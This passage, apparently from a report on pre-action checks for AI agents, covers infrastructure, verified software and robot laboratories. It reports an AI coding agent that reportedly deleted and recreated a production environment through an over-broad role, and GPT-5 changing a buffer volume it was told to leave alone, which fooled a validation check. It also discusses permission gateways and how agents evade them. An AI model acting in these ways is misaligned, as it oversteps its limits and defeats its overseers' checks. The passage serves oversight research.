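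Releasing updates in stages doesn't have to make them less frequent. For one system that runs customers' programs, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases in seven days, often with several in progress at once. Changes reach free customers first and the most critical groups last.

Engineers need a separate way to make repairs when the usual access systems fail. During both outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed, and some of those tools depended on services that had failed. A gatekeeper that ran on the network it protected could cause the same problem, because it might be down when engineers needed approval for a repair. Cloudflare has since set up backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. Backup access also lets people bypass the gatekeeper, so an operator has to limit who can use it and review each use.

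### An AI coding agent at AWS

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had contributed to an AWS outage the previous December. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

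Amazon disputed the story and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

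Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The details remain uncertain because the Financial Times's sources were anonymous and Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells. But the two accounts are compatible, since an agent may have made a poor choice and a role with overly broad permissions may have let it carry that choice out.

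Zelkova's method could have shown beforehand that the role allowed more than it should, if someone had written down what it was supposed to allow. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The review may add minutes or hours, but it seems that deleting and rebuilding a reporting tool could easily wait that long.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

An AI agent changes infrastructure through tool calls, which are requests to another program to run a command, edit a file or change a setting. In some jobs, most calls only read information. Somarouthu (2026), a developer on Kiro, reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that reads made up 96.9% of the tool calls by an agent that investigates alarms on the service. If each check took a minute, checking 1,000 calls would add almost 17 hours, but checking only the 31 that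 were not reads would add about half an hour.

Permission checks are much faster than that. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which a central component decides whether each step may go ahead. In a partial implementation, decisions took less than 10 microseconds. That would lengthen a 100-millisecond tool call by at most 0.01%, and a call of several seconds by an even smaller percentage.

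Tallam argues that ordinary policy software, such as Open Policy Agent or Amazon's Cedar, is not enough for agents because it evaluates each request separately. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send messages outside the company, but it should not do the first and then the second. The component Tallam proposes therefore tracks what has happened in the session, so even reads that are harmless in themselves need some record.

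The design also limits the authority that one party can pass to another. Suppose an engineer may read, change and delete a system, and gives a planning agent permission to read and change it. If the planner passes the job to a second agent, that agent cannot gain the power to delete the system, whatever the planner tells it. An agent that uses the engineer's role, as Kiro reportedly did, has all three powers. Tallam argues for the design's main properties from its structure but does not formally prove them, and has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

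*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) adds a signed record to the permission check. A contract fixes what an agent may do and for how long, a gateway approves or refuses each action before it runs, and a recorder signs what happened. If the whole record passes a set of tests, the system issues a certificate, which the agent's next task can require. Because the certificate comes after the action, it confirms that the agent stayed within its contract but doesn't predict the action's effects. The prototype, from Rhodes and Kang's own company, added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task. The system does not stop someone from hiding malicious instructions in a document the agent reads, but it limits a misled agent to what the contract allows.

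Even a permitted command may not work as written. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a verifier that checks, before a command runs, whether its syntax is correct, whether the program it names is installed, and whether that program accepts the options given. Althoubi tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these commands, 1,986 were valid and the rest contained deliberate errors.

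The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. Half of the checks took less than 2.55 milliseconds, and 99% finished within 3.05 milliseconds. The first check on a tool could take almost three seconds, because the verifier had to extract the list of options from the tool's help text. Every false alarm came from an option missing from that list. The first two tests never rejected a valid command, but on their own they caught only half of the errors. When the verifier skipped one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7% and it missed no additional errors in this benchmark.

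Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, presumably far more than a good agent would produce. If 50 commands in 1,000 were invalid, the verifier would catch about 48 of them but also reject 95 valid ones, so two-thirds of its rejections would be mistaken. At the lower false-alarm rate, it would still reject about 67 valid commands. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only if it fails one of the first two tests, and issuing a warning for a doubtful option.

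Althoubi assumes that the agent may be careless or confused but is not malicious. A malicious agent could write a harmful but valid command, and the verifier would let it through. Althoubi recommends a sandbox for an agent that tries to get around the check. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what any command can reach.

### Permitted calls with harmful consequences

A command to delete a production environment can pass all of these checks if the role allows deletion, the contract has not expired, the program is installed and its options exist. The checks show that the agent is allowed to make the call and that the call will run, but not whether customers will lose a service as a result.

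To certify the consequences, a gatekeeper would need a world model of the infrastructure that covers which services use the environment, whether a recent backup exists, whether anyone has shown that it can be restored, and how long rebuilding takes. The specification might require that no customer-facing service be unavailable for more than five minutes. Checking a predicted outage against that limit is trivial, but making a reliable prediction might require rebuilding a copy of the environment first, which could take hours. Some dependencies may also be missing from every inventory, as Cloudflare's engineers found with their database query.

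Waiting for such a check creates another difficulty, because the system can change in the meantime. Althoubi measured a small version of this problem with edits to program files. Edits that identified their target by line number damaged 99.1% of the files without any error message when someone had since added or removed a line above the target. Edits that quoted the code they were meant to replace never went to the wrong place if the software required an exact and unambiguous match, but the software rejected many of them after other changes to the file.

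A certificate for an infrastructure change can use the same precaution. It would list the facts the approval depends on. For a database deletion, these might be that no service has used the database since Monday and that the backup dates from last night. Just before the deletion, a fast check would test whether these facts still hold. If one has changed, the gatekeeper blocks the deletion and the longer analysis starts again.

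Operators can also make the action easier to reverse. They can disconnect a database, wait a week to see whether anything breaks, and only then delete it. Amazon's key service similarly waits between 7 and 30 days before deleting an encryption key, because data encrypted with a deleted key is lost for good. The customer can cancel the deletion at any time during the wait.

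## Software: proving code before it is deployed

Developers rarely deploy new code as soon as they write it, so a gatekeeper could search for a proof in the meantime. They usually submit the code as a pull request (PR), a request to merge a change into the team's shared code. Automated tests run, a colleague reviews the change, and after the merge the company releases the new version, often in stages. A program also stays the same until someone edits it, whereas infrastructure may change while an operator waits for a proposed change to be certified.

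### How long new code already waits

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. It measured the time from the first commit (the first saved version of a change) until the team merged or closed the pull request. At the peak, one in ten merged pull requests took longer than about 66 hours. The measured time includes some of the time spent writing the code but excludes any staged release after the merge.

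Other code hardly waits at all. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests (PRs) that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged PRs a quarter, reports that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the PRs written without AI. For developers who run fleets of AI agents, the share fell below 30%, from an already low 50% or so in early 2024. For code like this, a gatekeeper would add a new delay, but it might also be the only check before release.

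### Why proofs suit programs

Programming languages and processors follow exact rules, so engineers can write a much more complete world model for a program than for a car in traffic. One certificate also covers every later run of the program, so even a long search for a proof adds very little time per run.

Such a proof can specify a system's behavior exactly. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The kernel is the core part that controls memory and hardware. Their theorem covers the exact bytes of the compiled file, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. They proved, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can only print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

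The theorem doesn't guarantee that anything will appear. A system that froze would satisfy it, although xv6 does print the words when it is run. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program reading another's data. Even an exact world model can contain mistakes. Besides 11 bugs in xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one in the processor model they relied on, which comes from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V processor standard.

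If a developer changes one line of xv6, the compiled file changes and the theorem no longer applies to it. Someone then has to repair the proof, though most of it would probably carry over.

### The eBPF verifier in Linux

Linux already checks one kind of program before running it. eBPF lets users add small programs to a running kernel, for instance to filter network traffic. An error in one could crash the whole computer, so the kernel runs a verifier when someone loads the program. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the verifier works through the program symbolically, using ranges of possible values instead of particular ones. The program must pass before the kernel translates it into machine instructions and lets it run. The verifier does not have to check it again at each run.

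The verifier tries to prove that the program uses memory safely and always finishes. It limits its work by rejecting loops without a fixed bound and programs that are too long. *SafeBPF* (2024) gives the maximum as 4,096 instructions for ordinary users and 1 million for privileged ones. Even a short program can be hard to check, since 20 yes-or-no branches in a row can produce over a million paths.

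These limits exclude some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made to popular eBPF projects after the verifier rejected safe code. In 27 of them, developers had to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of another program, BMC, had to split it into seven parts.

The verifier also rejects safe programs because it tracks each value separately. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. If the first record takes up *n* bytes, the second starts at byte *n* and has at most 800 − *n* bytes, so it can never go past byte 800. But the verifier only tracks that the second record's starting point and length are each between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the record might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the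 program.

Sometimes the compiler causes the problem. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct program that adds one to a number. The verifier rejects it when it is compiled without optimisation. The verifier may also reject a safe program because of an unsafe instruction on a branch that can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes a modified verifier that detects such branches. It accepted five safe test programs that the standard verifier rejected, and verification took about 1.5% longer on average.

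Rejecting a program leaves the kernel unchanged, which is usually safe. But if the program was meant to block an attack, the attack continues until a developer rewrites the program.

### Checking a proof in microseconds

Two research projects let programmers supply a proof where the verifier fails. The kernel generates a formula for the case in which the program reaches the doubtful instruction and the instruction is unsafe. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that this case is impossible, and the kernel checks every step of the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Its central step is that *n* + (800 − *n*) = 800.

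Cai and colleagues timed the checks inside the kernel. For 98.6% of the certificates, a check took 12 to 13 microseconds. For the larger ones, the median was 110 microseconds with the existing checker and 55 with Keel, their replacement. This difference matters little because loading a program is not urgent, but an attacker could try to tie up the kernel with huge certificates. Keel therefore limits its time and memory in proportion to the size of the input, and rejects any certificate that exceeds those limits.

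A fast checker is no use if it accepts false proofs. While formalising the existing checker, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. One rule for comparing products was correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. In 8 bits, which can hold −128 to 127, 64 × 2 comes out as −128. The rule could therefore "prove" a false statement, from which anything can be derived. Cai and colleagues used this rule to write a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted for any program.

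That checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with the few hundred that Dalrymple and colleagues consider enough for a gatekeeper. Cai and colleagues proved that Keel accepts only valid certificates. The part of the proof linking Keel's C code to its specification is 52,398 lines long. AI tools helped write it, and Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, confirmed it. Users must still trust Lean, the C compiler, the models of the kernel and the C language, and the eBPF verifier that generates the formula.

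Published accounts of whole verified operating systems tend to give the effort of writing the proof, and less often the time needed to check it. The best-known case is seL4, a small kernel whose verification took about twenty person-years, according to *Pre-QED* (2026). The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long. At 50 lines a second, which is only a guess, checking it would take about nine hours on one processor, or about 17 minutes on 32 processors if its parts did not depend on each other. Either time would fit into most release schedules.

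Some tools don't fully separate finding a proof from checking it. In Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, programmers supply hints and a solver finds the remaining steps. Checking the result normally means running the solver again, which repeats part of the search.

### How fast AI systems find proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that in September 2025, GPT-5 solved 76.4% of one set of programming tasks in Dafny, but only 30.7% in Verus. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that by December, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 83% to 100% of proof tasks taken from real Rust systems, depending on the project. Project averages ranged from 1.3 to 32 minutes and from about $2 to $33 per task.

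VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, contains about a thousand problems from programming competitions. Given the program and its specification, GPT-5.5 produced a valid Verus proof on the first attempt for 13.95% of the problems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had used Lean to prove all 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems. Three agents worked in parallel for about 35 hours, and the work cost $1,792 in total.

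| Per proof | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3.4 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 69.7 minutes |
| Cost | $1.20 | $1.35 | $2.40 | $5.67 |

The jump from 14% to 100% overstates the progress, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt in a different proof system, while the agents had up to three hours to test and correct their proofs in Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues also work for a company that develops the verifier. Still, when they gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one.

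In a second run, GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 took over the 179 it could not prove. The recorded cost fell by 64%, but the median time rose to 32 minutes, partly because of abandoned attempts. The savings are worth the longer wait for a code change that will spend two days in review anyway.

Competition problems are short, and a judge had already accepted the solutions. Agents do worse when they have to build a whole verified project. In *Vero* (2026), 82 of 344 runs succeeded completely. Agents settled on a program early and then kept adding to the proofs until time ran out. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes another system, which proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. That would save people a great deal of work, but a gatekeeper could not accept a kernel proof with more than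 a fifth of its theorems unproved.

Larger proofs are possible when people guide the agents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days to verify the xv6 kernel, including the time to develop their verification framework. The proof has about 240 lines for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. They planned its structure themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents converted a verified C compiler and its proofs to Lean in six weeks, using 83.53 billion tokens (the pieces of text that AI models read and write). These agents had an existing proof to follow, which a gatekeeper for new code would not have.

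Failed proof searches can cost more than successful ones. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) puts the cost of an attempt that hit a one-hour time limit at about $11. A gatekeeper would see many such failures if developers submitted faulty code, because there is no proof that faulty code is correct.

The axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a proof may use must also be settled beforehand. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 at its low-effort setting solved 99 of 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 87 under a stricter rule on axioms.

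### When every change can wait but the queue grows

Most changes could wait an hour for a proof, and many could wait a day. But if changes arrive faster than the gatekeeper can check them, the wait keeps growing.

Suppose a checker needs six minutes per change on average, so it can handle ten an hour. If changes arrive at random and the checking times vary randomly as well, a standard formula from queueing theory gives:

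average time from arrival to result = 1 ÷ (checking rate − arrival rate)

| Changes arriving per hour | Average time from arrival to result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 10 hours |
| 12 | no stable average; the queue grows by 2 changes an hour |

Each check takes six minutes in every row. If 12 changes arrive every hour around the clock, the queue reaches 240 changes after five days, and a new one waits 24 hours. After 15 days, the wait is three days.

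Something similar happened with human reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, active developers were each writing 44.3 PRs a month, up from 21.2. The total number of PRs rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

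If the company had started with 100 PRs a day and the capacity to review 120, it would have ended with 310 a day and the capacity to review 180. The queue would then have grown by 130 PRs a day, reaching 2,600 after 20 working days. A new PR would then have waited more than 14 working days for review.

The company avoided this by reviewing less thoroughly. The share of PRs reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written reviewer comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools reviewed 84% of PRs by the end, up from about 19%. For PRs with a written comment, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose from about 63 hours to 114, then fell to about 73.

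The share of PRs that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, though He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case for AI coding, so the increase in PRs may be smaller elsewhere. But the reviewers' experience suggests that if an approval step falls behind, people will soon look for ways around it, even when no single change is urgent.

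Adding automated proving agents is easier than adding reviewers. If each of the 310 daily changes needed ten theorems, and each proof took the 4.3-minute average from VeriContest, ten agents working around the clock could keep up. At $1.35 a proof, this would cost about $4,200 a day, or $13.50 per change.

Faulty code would raise these figures. If 5% of the theorems were false and the agents spent the full three hours on each, the average search would take 13.1 minutes and the company would need 29 agents. A one-hour limit would reduce the number of agents to 16, but would have cut off the slowest successful proof in the VeriContest run. Running tests before the search would probably help more, since they would catch many false theorems in seconds.

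Changes also affect each other. With 310 merges a day, the program changes every 4.6 minutes on average, so a 17-minute check of the whole program would be out of date before it finished. Developers can avoid this by proving each function separately, relying only on the specifications of the functions it calls. If someone rewrites one function and it still meets its specification, the other proofs remain valid.

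### Security patches

A patch for a security hole has a tighter deadline, because attackers may already be using the hole. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days, so on average attacks began a week before the patch came out. Most attacks could still have come after the patch, since a few very early ones can pull the mean below zero. For example, the mean would also be −7 days if attackers exploited nine holes three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it.

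Attackers are exploiting newly disclosed vulnerabilities more often. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious ones exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), which summarises Verizon's annual report on data breaches, reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and that the median time organisations took to install patches had risen from 32 days.

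For a customer who takes 32 days to install a patch, a 70-minute proof search adds about 0.15% to the delay. But some customers install patches at once, and if they are under attack, an extra 70 minutes could be harmful. The supplier could first prove only that the patch fixes the vulnerability, or that the program still behaves as before on all other inputs, and leave the rest of the proof until after the release. It could also switch off the affected feature in the meantime. Skipping every check would be risky, as CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's outages showed.

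Proofs can also make emergencies rarer. A program proved free of memory errors should not need an urgent patch for one, unless the proof rests on a wrong assumption. Suppliers are therefore better off looking for a proof in the months before an attack than in the hours after it.

### Specifications that miss the intention

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which may differ from what the user wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls this the intent gap. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. An AI system could write a specification for either reading and prove that its program meets it, but only the user knows which reading is right.

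Experts also miss gaps in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

An automated test found the mistake. The test takes a correct example, changes the output and checks whether the specification still accepts it. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. If the specification also accepts an empty result, it is too weak. Serbanuta and colleagues used this kind of test on their translated specifications. It validated 658 of the 1,007, and an AI agent reviewed the others, though in some groups it reviewed only a sample.

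But someone has to supply the correct examples. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The tasks were benchmark problems, and Lahiri acknowledges that real software, with its many connected parts, will be harder.

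More recent projects have run into the same problem. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and proved in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. The cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. But one program passed every proof even though it derived encryption keys with parts in the wrong order. Two computers running that program might still communicate, since both would make the same mistake. Tests against known results or other people's software can reveal such errors.

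A proof may also cover fewer situations than it seems to. In an example from *Pre-QED*, a test program opens a file-like object, reads from it once and closes it, so a proof about that program doesn't cover a user who reads twice. *Pre-QED* recommends proving the property for every sequence of operations the rules allow.

For many gatekeepers, the intent gap is narrower than Lahiri's examples suggest. The eBPF verifier checks every program against the same specification, and a program that removes the wrong duplicates can still be harmless to the kernel. A gatekeeper for payments would need more information about the user's intent, because a transfer to the wrong person may still be valid.

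When each change needs its own specification, the main delay may shift from proving the code to having people read the specifications. If a person took 15 minutes to read each one, 310 changes a day would require 77.5 hours of reading, the work of about ten full-time staff. The real number would be lower because a change that only makes a function faster can keep its old specification. New features would probably take up most of the readers' time.

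## Laboratory protocols: enough time but incomplete models

An experiment in a robot laboratory can often wait hours or days for a check, but any model the checker could use may leave out the experiment's most important effects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could prove theorems about xv6 because a processor follows written rules, but nobody has written such rules for a living cell, or even for a tube of cell extract.

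### From an AI design to a robot

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robot laboratory in Boston. They wanted to produce a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of broken-up bacteria. Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty told R&D World that people chose this problem. GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures.

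Each design filled a plastic plate with 384 small wells. It contained 78 different mixtures, four copies of each, and some controls. A design reached the robots in five steps:

1. GPT-5 wrote a file listing the reagents and volumes for each mixture.
2. A validation program checked the layout, the controls, the number of copies, whether each reagent was available and whether each volume was allowed. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed.
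3. The team chose among the valid designs. In four of the six rounds it used scores from a language model, and in the other two it used no scores.
4. Ginkgo's software converted the chosen designs into instructions for the instruments and scheduled the runs.
5. Robots dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates and measured the protein. People prepared the materials and loaded them.

GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round. Ginkgo's staff had written the instructions for the instruments beforehand, and GPT-5 could only fill in the values, which resembles advance certification.

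The six rounds used 480 plates and tested 29,527 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 reactions for the whole project. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous best reported cost of $698. All of the paper's authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work.

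### Hours to run, weeks per round

The project took six months, including two for the last three rounds, so the later rounds took about 20 days each and the earlier ones about 40. The table compares these times with a robot program check from *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026), a separate project.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Checking a robot's program against laboratory rules | 6–57 seconds |
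| Incubating a plate | usually 20 hours, sometimes 6 or up to 30 |
| Completing one round | about 20–40 days |

A 57-second check adds less than 0.1% to a 20-hour incubation. A day-long check would lengthen a 20-day round by 5%, and a laboratory could check all the plates in a round at the same time.

Obtaining materials can take longer than any safety check. After the second round, the team asked GPT-5 to rank the new reagents it had suggested, bought the ones that were available, and added them in the third or fourth round.

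Waiting is harmless only before the robot mixes anything. When the laboratory's instruments were busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, and the reactions could continue in the meantime. A gatekeeper should therefore finish its checks before the first irreversible step, or at least confirm that the protocol allows a pause.

### Two plates that passed the checks

Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 designs, both after the robots had run them.

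In one case, GPT-5 tried to make room for more reagents by changing the buffer volume, which it was supposed to leave alone. Each well should have held 20 microlitres (µL): 5 of cell extract, 2 of DNA, 2 of a basic buffer and 11 of other reagents. If GPT-5 had entered 0.5 µL of buffer and 12.5 µL of other reagents, for example, the file would still have totalled 20 µL. But the laboratory always dispensed 2 µL of buffer, so the well would have received 21.5 µL. The check relied on a number that GPT-5 could change, the kind of weakness that the SEC's ban on customer-supplied software is meant to prevent. The team later corrected the validation program.

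The other flaw was a unit conversion error. To convert nanolitres to microlitres, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand, which would turn 5,000 nL into 0.005 µL instead of 5 µL. Of the listed reagents, the wells received only glucose and ribose, and they produced no protein.

A programming language with types for units could prevent this. Volumes in nanolitres and microlitres would have different types, and the compiler would either convert between them correctly or reject the program. Better checks could have caught both flaws in well under a second, without any knowledge of biology.

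### What a program can check before the run

Suppose a 2 ml tube already holds 1.5 ml, and a protocol adds 0.4 ml and then 0.2 ml. The total would be 2.1 ml, so a checker rejects the last step.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that checks several such limits in a simulated laboratory before a run. The limits cover container capacity, space around moving parts, shaking speed and combinations of chemicals that could react dangerously. The design draws on *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes several layers of protection for AI-run laboratories, including formal limits on what the equipment may do.

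Some conditions depend on what has just happened, so a program has to check them during the run. *LabEvolver* (2026) checks whether each action is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment, and is physically possible before sending it to the robot. For example, it does not let a robotic arm pick up a pH meter while still holding a test tube.

| Question | Can a program answer it before the action? |
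|---|---|
| Will a container overflow? | Yes, if the starting volumes are right |
| Will the arm hit something? | Yes, if the equipment is where the program expects it |
| Is the heater set above its limit? | Yes, but a reaction may produce its own heat |
| Will two incompatible chemicals meet? | Yes, for pairs on the list |
| Is the instrument free and ready? | Yes, just before the action |
| How much protein will a new mixture produce? | No |
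| What will a new piece of DNA do in a cell? | Not reliably |

The conditions in the table matter because people usually load the robot's deck, the surface that holds its plates, tips and reagents. According to *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026), robots generally have no system to confirm that the deck matches the layout specified in the program. If someone swaps two bottles, the robot may mix an acid with bleach despite a correct proof that the program never does so. Barcodes and cameras can reduce this risk, and a laboratory usually has time to use both.

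### Rules that nobody has written

A list of rules protects only against the hazards it covers. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates written safety rules into a form that a program can check before each action. Its tests covered 70 unsafe and 30 safe simulated situations.

With rules that people had translated correctly, the program caught 54 of the 70 hazards and wrongly objected to 4 of the 30 safe situations. The system lacked the checks needed to catch the other 16 hazards, such as tracking the heat a reaction gives off. With rules translated by a language model, the program caught only 41.

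More time would not have helped the program catch the 16 missed hazards, because it had no rules for them. But a laboratory could use the time between experiments to add rules. It could also have a chemist read the translations, which would probably catch some of the other 13 hazards.

Other rules protect the experiment's results. PCR, a method for copying DNA, normally includes a control well with no DNA to copy. If DNA appears there, something has contaminated the plate. A robot that reuses a pipette tip may carry DNA into this well and make the control useless, even when every movement is physically safe and the program passes the manufacturer's simulator.

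Setty and colleagues gave five language models 22 rules of this kind and asked each to check 24 robot programs. Every model found all 13 errors the team had planted. The models also found real errors in two of the manufacturer's tutorials, which the team had assumed to be correct. Each model wrongly flagged one to three of the nine remaining programs. A simpler checker that only searched for patterns in the code missed five errors.

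Each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so we can learn little from the perfect detection rate about errors that no rule covers. The language model also gives a judgement rather than a certificate that a small checker could confirm. Its verdict is still useful when a false alarm takes a few minutes of a scientist's time and a missed error wastes a day's run.

### Translating protocols written for people

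By using fixed procedures, Ginkgo avoided the difficult task of translating written protocols into machine instructions. Most protocols are written for people, who can guess what "add an appropriate amount of buffer" means. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to translate such protocols into instructions for 45 kinds of laboratory equipment. Its system first checks the protocol for mistakes, then describes the experiment without reference to any particular machine, and finally assigns each part to a machine or a person.

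Of the code generated for the parts that a machine should have carried out, 63.3% satisfied the device's limits and passed a simulator where one was available. Code that runs may still carry out the wrong experiment. Two language models scored how well the code matched the intended experiment, and the average was 53.8 out of 100. Li and colleagues did not run the experiments in a laboratory.

The system was much better at recognising mistakes than at repairing them. When the team deleted an important step from a protocol, the best version identified the type of mistake in 93.8% of cases, but its repairs scored only 44.4 out of 100. For 259 protocols with real mistakes, written by teams in a student biology competition, the figures were 76.8% and 55.5. A gatekeeper could reasonably use the system to send doubtful protocols back to a scientist. But all the test protocols contained mistakes,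 so the tests did not measure how often it would flag a correct one.

Simulators help with part of the problem. *PRISM* (2026) notes that simulators in earlier projects caught syntax errors in the code, but physical failures persisted without a good simulation of the surroundings. For example, simulating the arm's path does not show whether a bubble has entered the pipette.

### Why mixtures and cells are hard to predict

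Ginkgo's results show how much protein yield can vary between containers even when the recipe stays the same. The table gives the protein yields of three of the best mixtures, in grams per litre, in three kinds of container. The volume was 20 µL each time.

| Mixture | 2 ml tube | 96-well plate | 384-well plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost per gram in tubes | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Most consistent across containers | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
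| Highest yield in 96-well plates | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

Two mixtures that performed equally well in tubes differed by more than a factor of two in the 96-well plate. Smith and colleagues think the containers mainly affect how much oxygen reaches the mixture. A world model would have to include that effect, along with the quality of each batch of cell extract and many reactions between the ingredients.

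In the first round, even copies of the same mixture on the same plate often varied by more than 40%. Diluting some reagents and changing others made the robots more accurate and reduced the typical variation to 17%. Some of the uncertainty therefore came from the equipment, and the team could reduce it without understanding the biology any better.

In the first three rounds, another language model scored the designs in the role of a senior scientist, but this did not clearly help either. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. The scores were clearly not a substitute for the experiment, but without a controlled comparison, the team could not rule out that they had some value.

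One of the best mixtures also worked less well for other proteins. The team tried twelve, and a standard laboratory test detected six of them while another test detected nine. The behavior of a new piece of DNA in a living cell is even harder to predict, because the cell grows, regulates its own genes and may mutate.

In an experiment like this one, a wrong prediction wastes money and a day. The same uncertainty matters much more when an AI system designs something that could harm people. A gatekeeper would then need a bound on the harm rather than a good estimate of the yield.

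### Heaters, pressure and pipettes

Some decisions in a laboratory cannot wait. A faulty heater that warms a block by 5 °C a second takes it from 60 °C to 100 °C in eight seconds. A thermal cut-out switches off the heater at a fixed temperature, and a relief valve opens at a fixed pressure. Engineers can test both in advance, as they can with relays on the power grid.

Monitoring with cameras is slower. Setty and colleagues built a camera-based monitor for a low-cost robot that has no sensors to detect whether it has drawn up the right amount of liquid. After a failed transfer, the monitor took about 9.5 seconds to collect images and have a language model assess them, and the robot stopped after about 13 seconds. If the robot uses the same tip for several wells, it may already have contaminated the next one by then.

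The monitor also missed many failures. In live tests with its default settings, it caught three of five incomplete transfers of red dye and none of five with water, which is almost invisible in a clear tip. In a larger set of recordings, it caught 23 of 36 failures but flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. More expensive robots measure the pressure inside each pipette, so they don't have to rely on what a camera can see.

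Stopping the robot is usually a good fallback, but it does not stop a chemical reaction. A reaction that produces heat may still need cooling after the arm has stopped, so the certificate should cover the pause as well as the planned run.

### Ordering synthetic DNA

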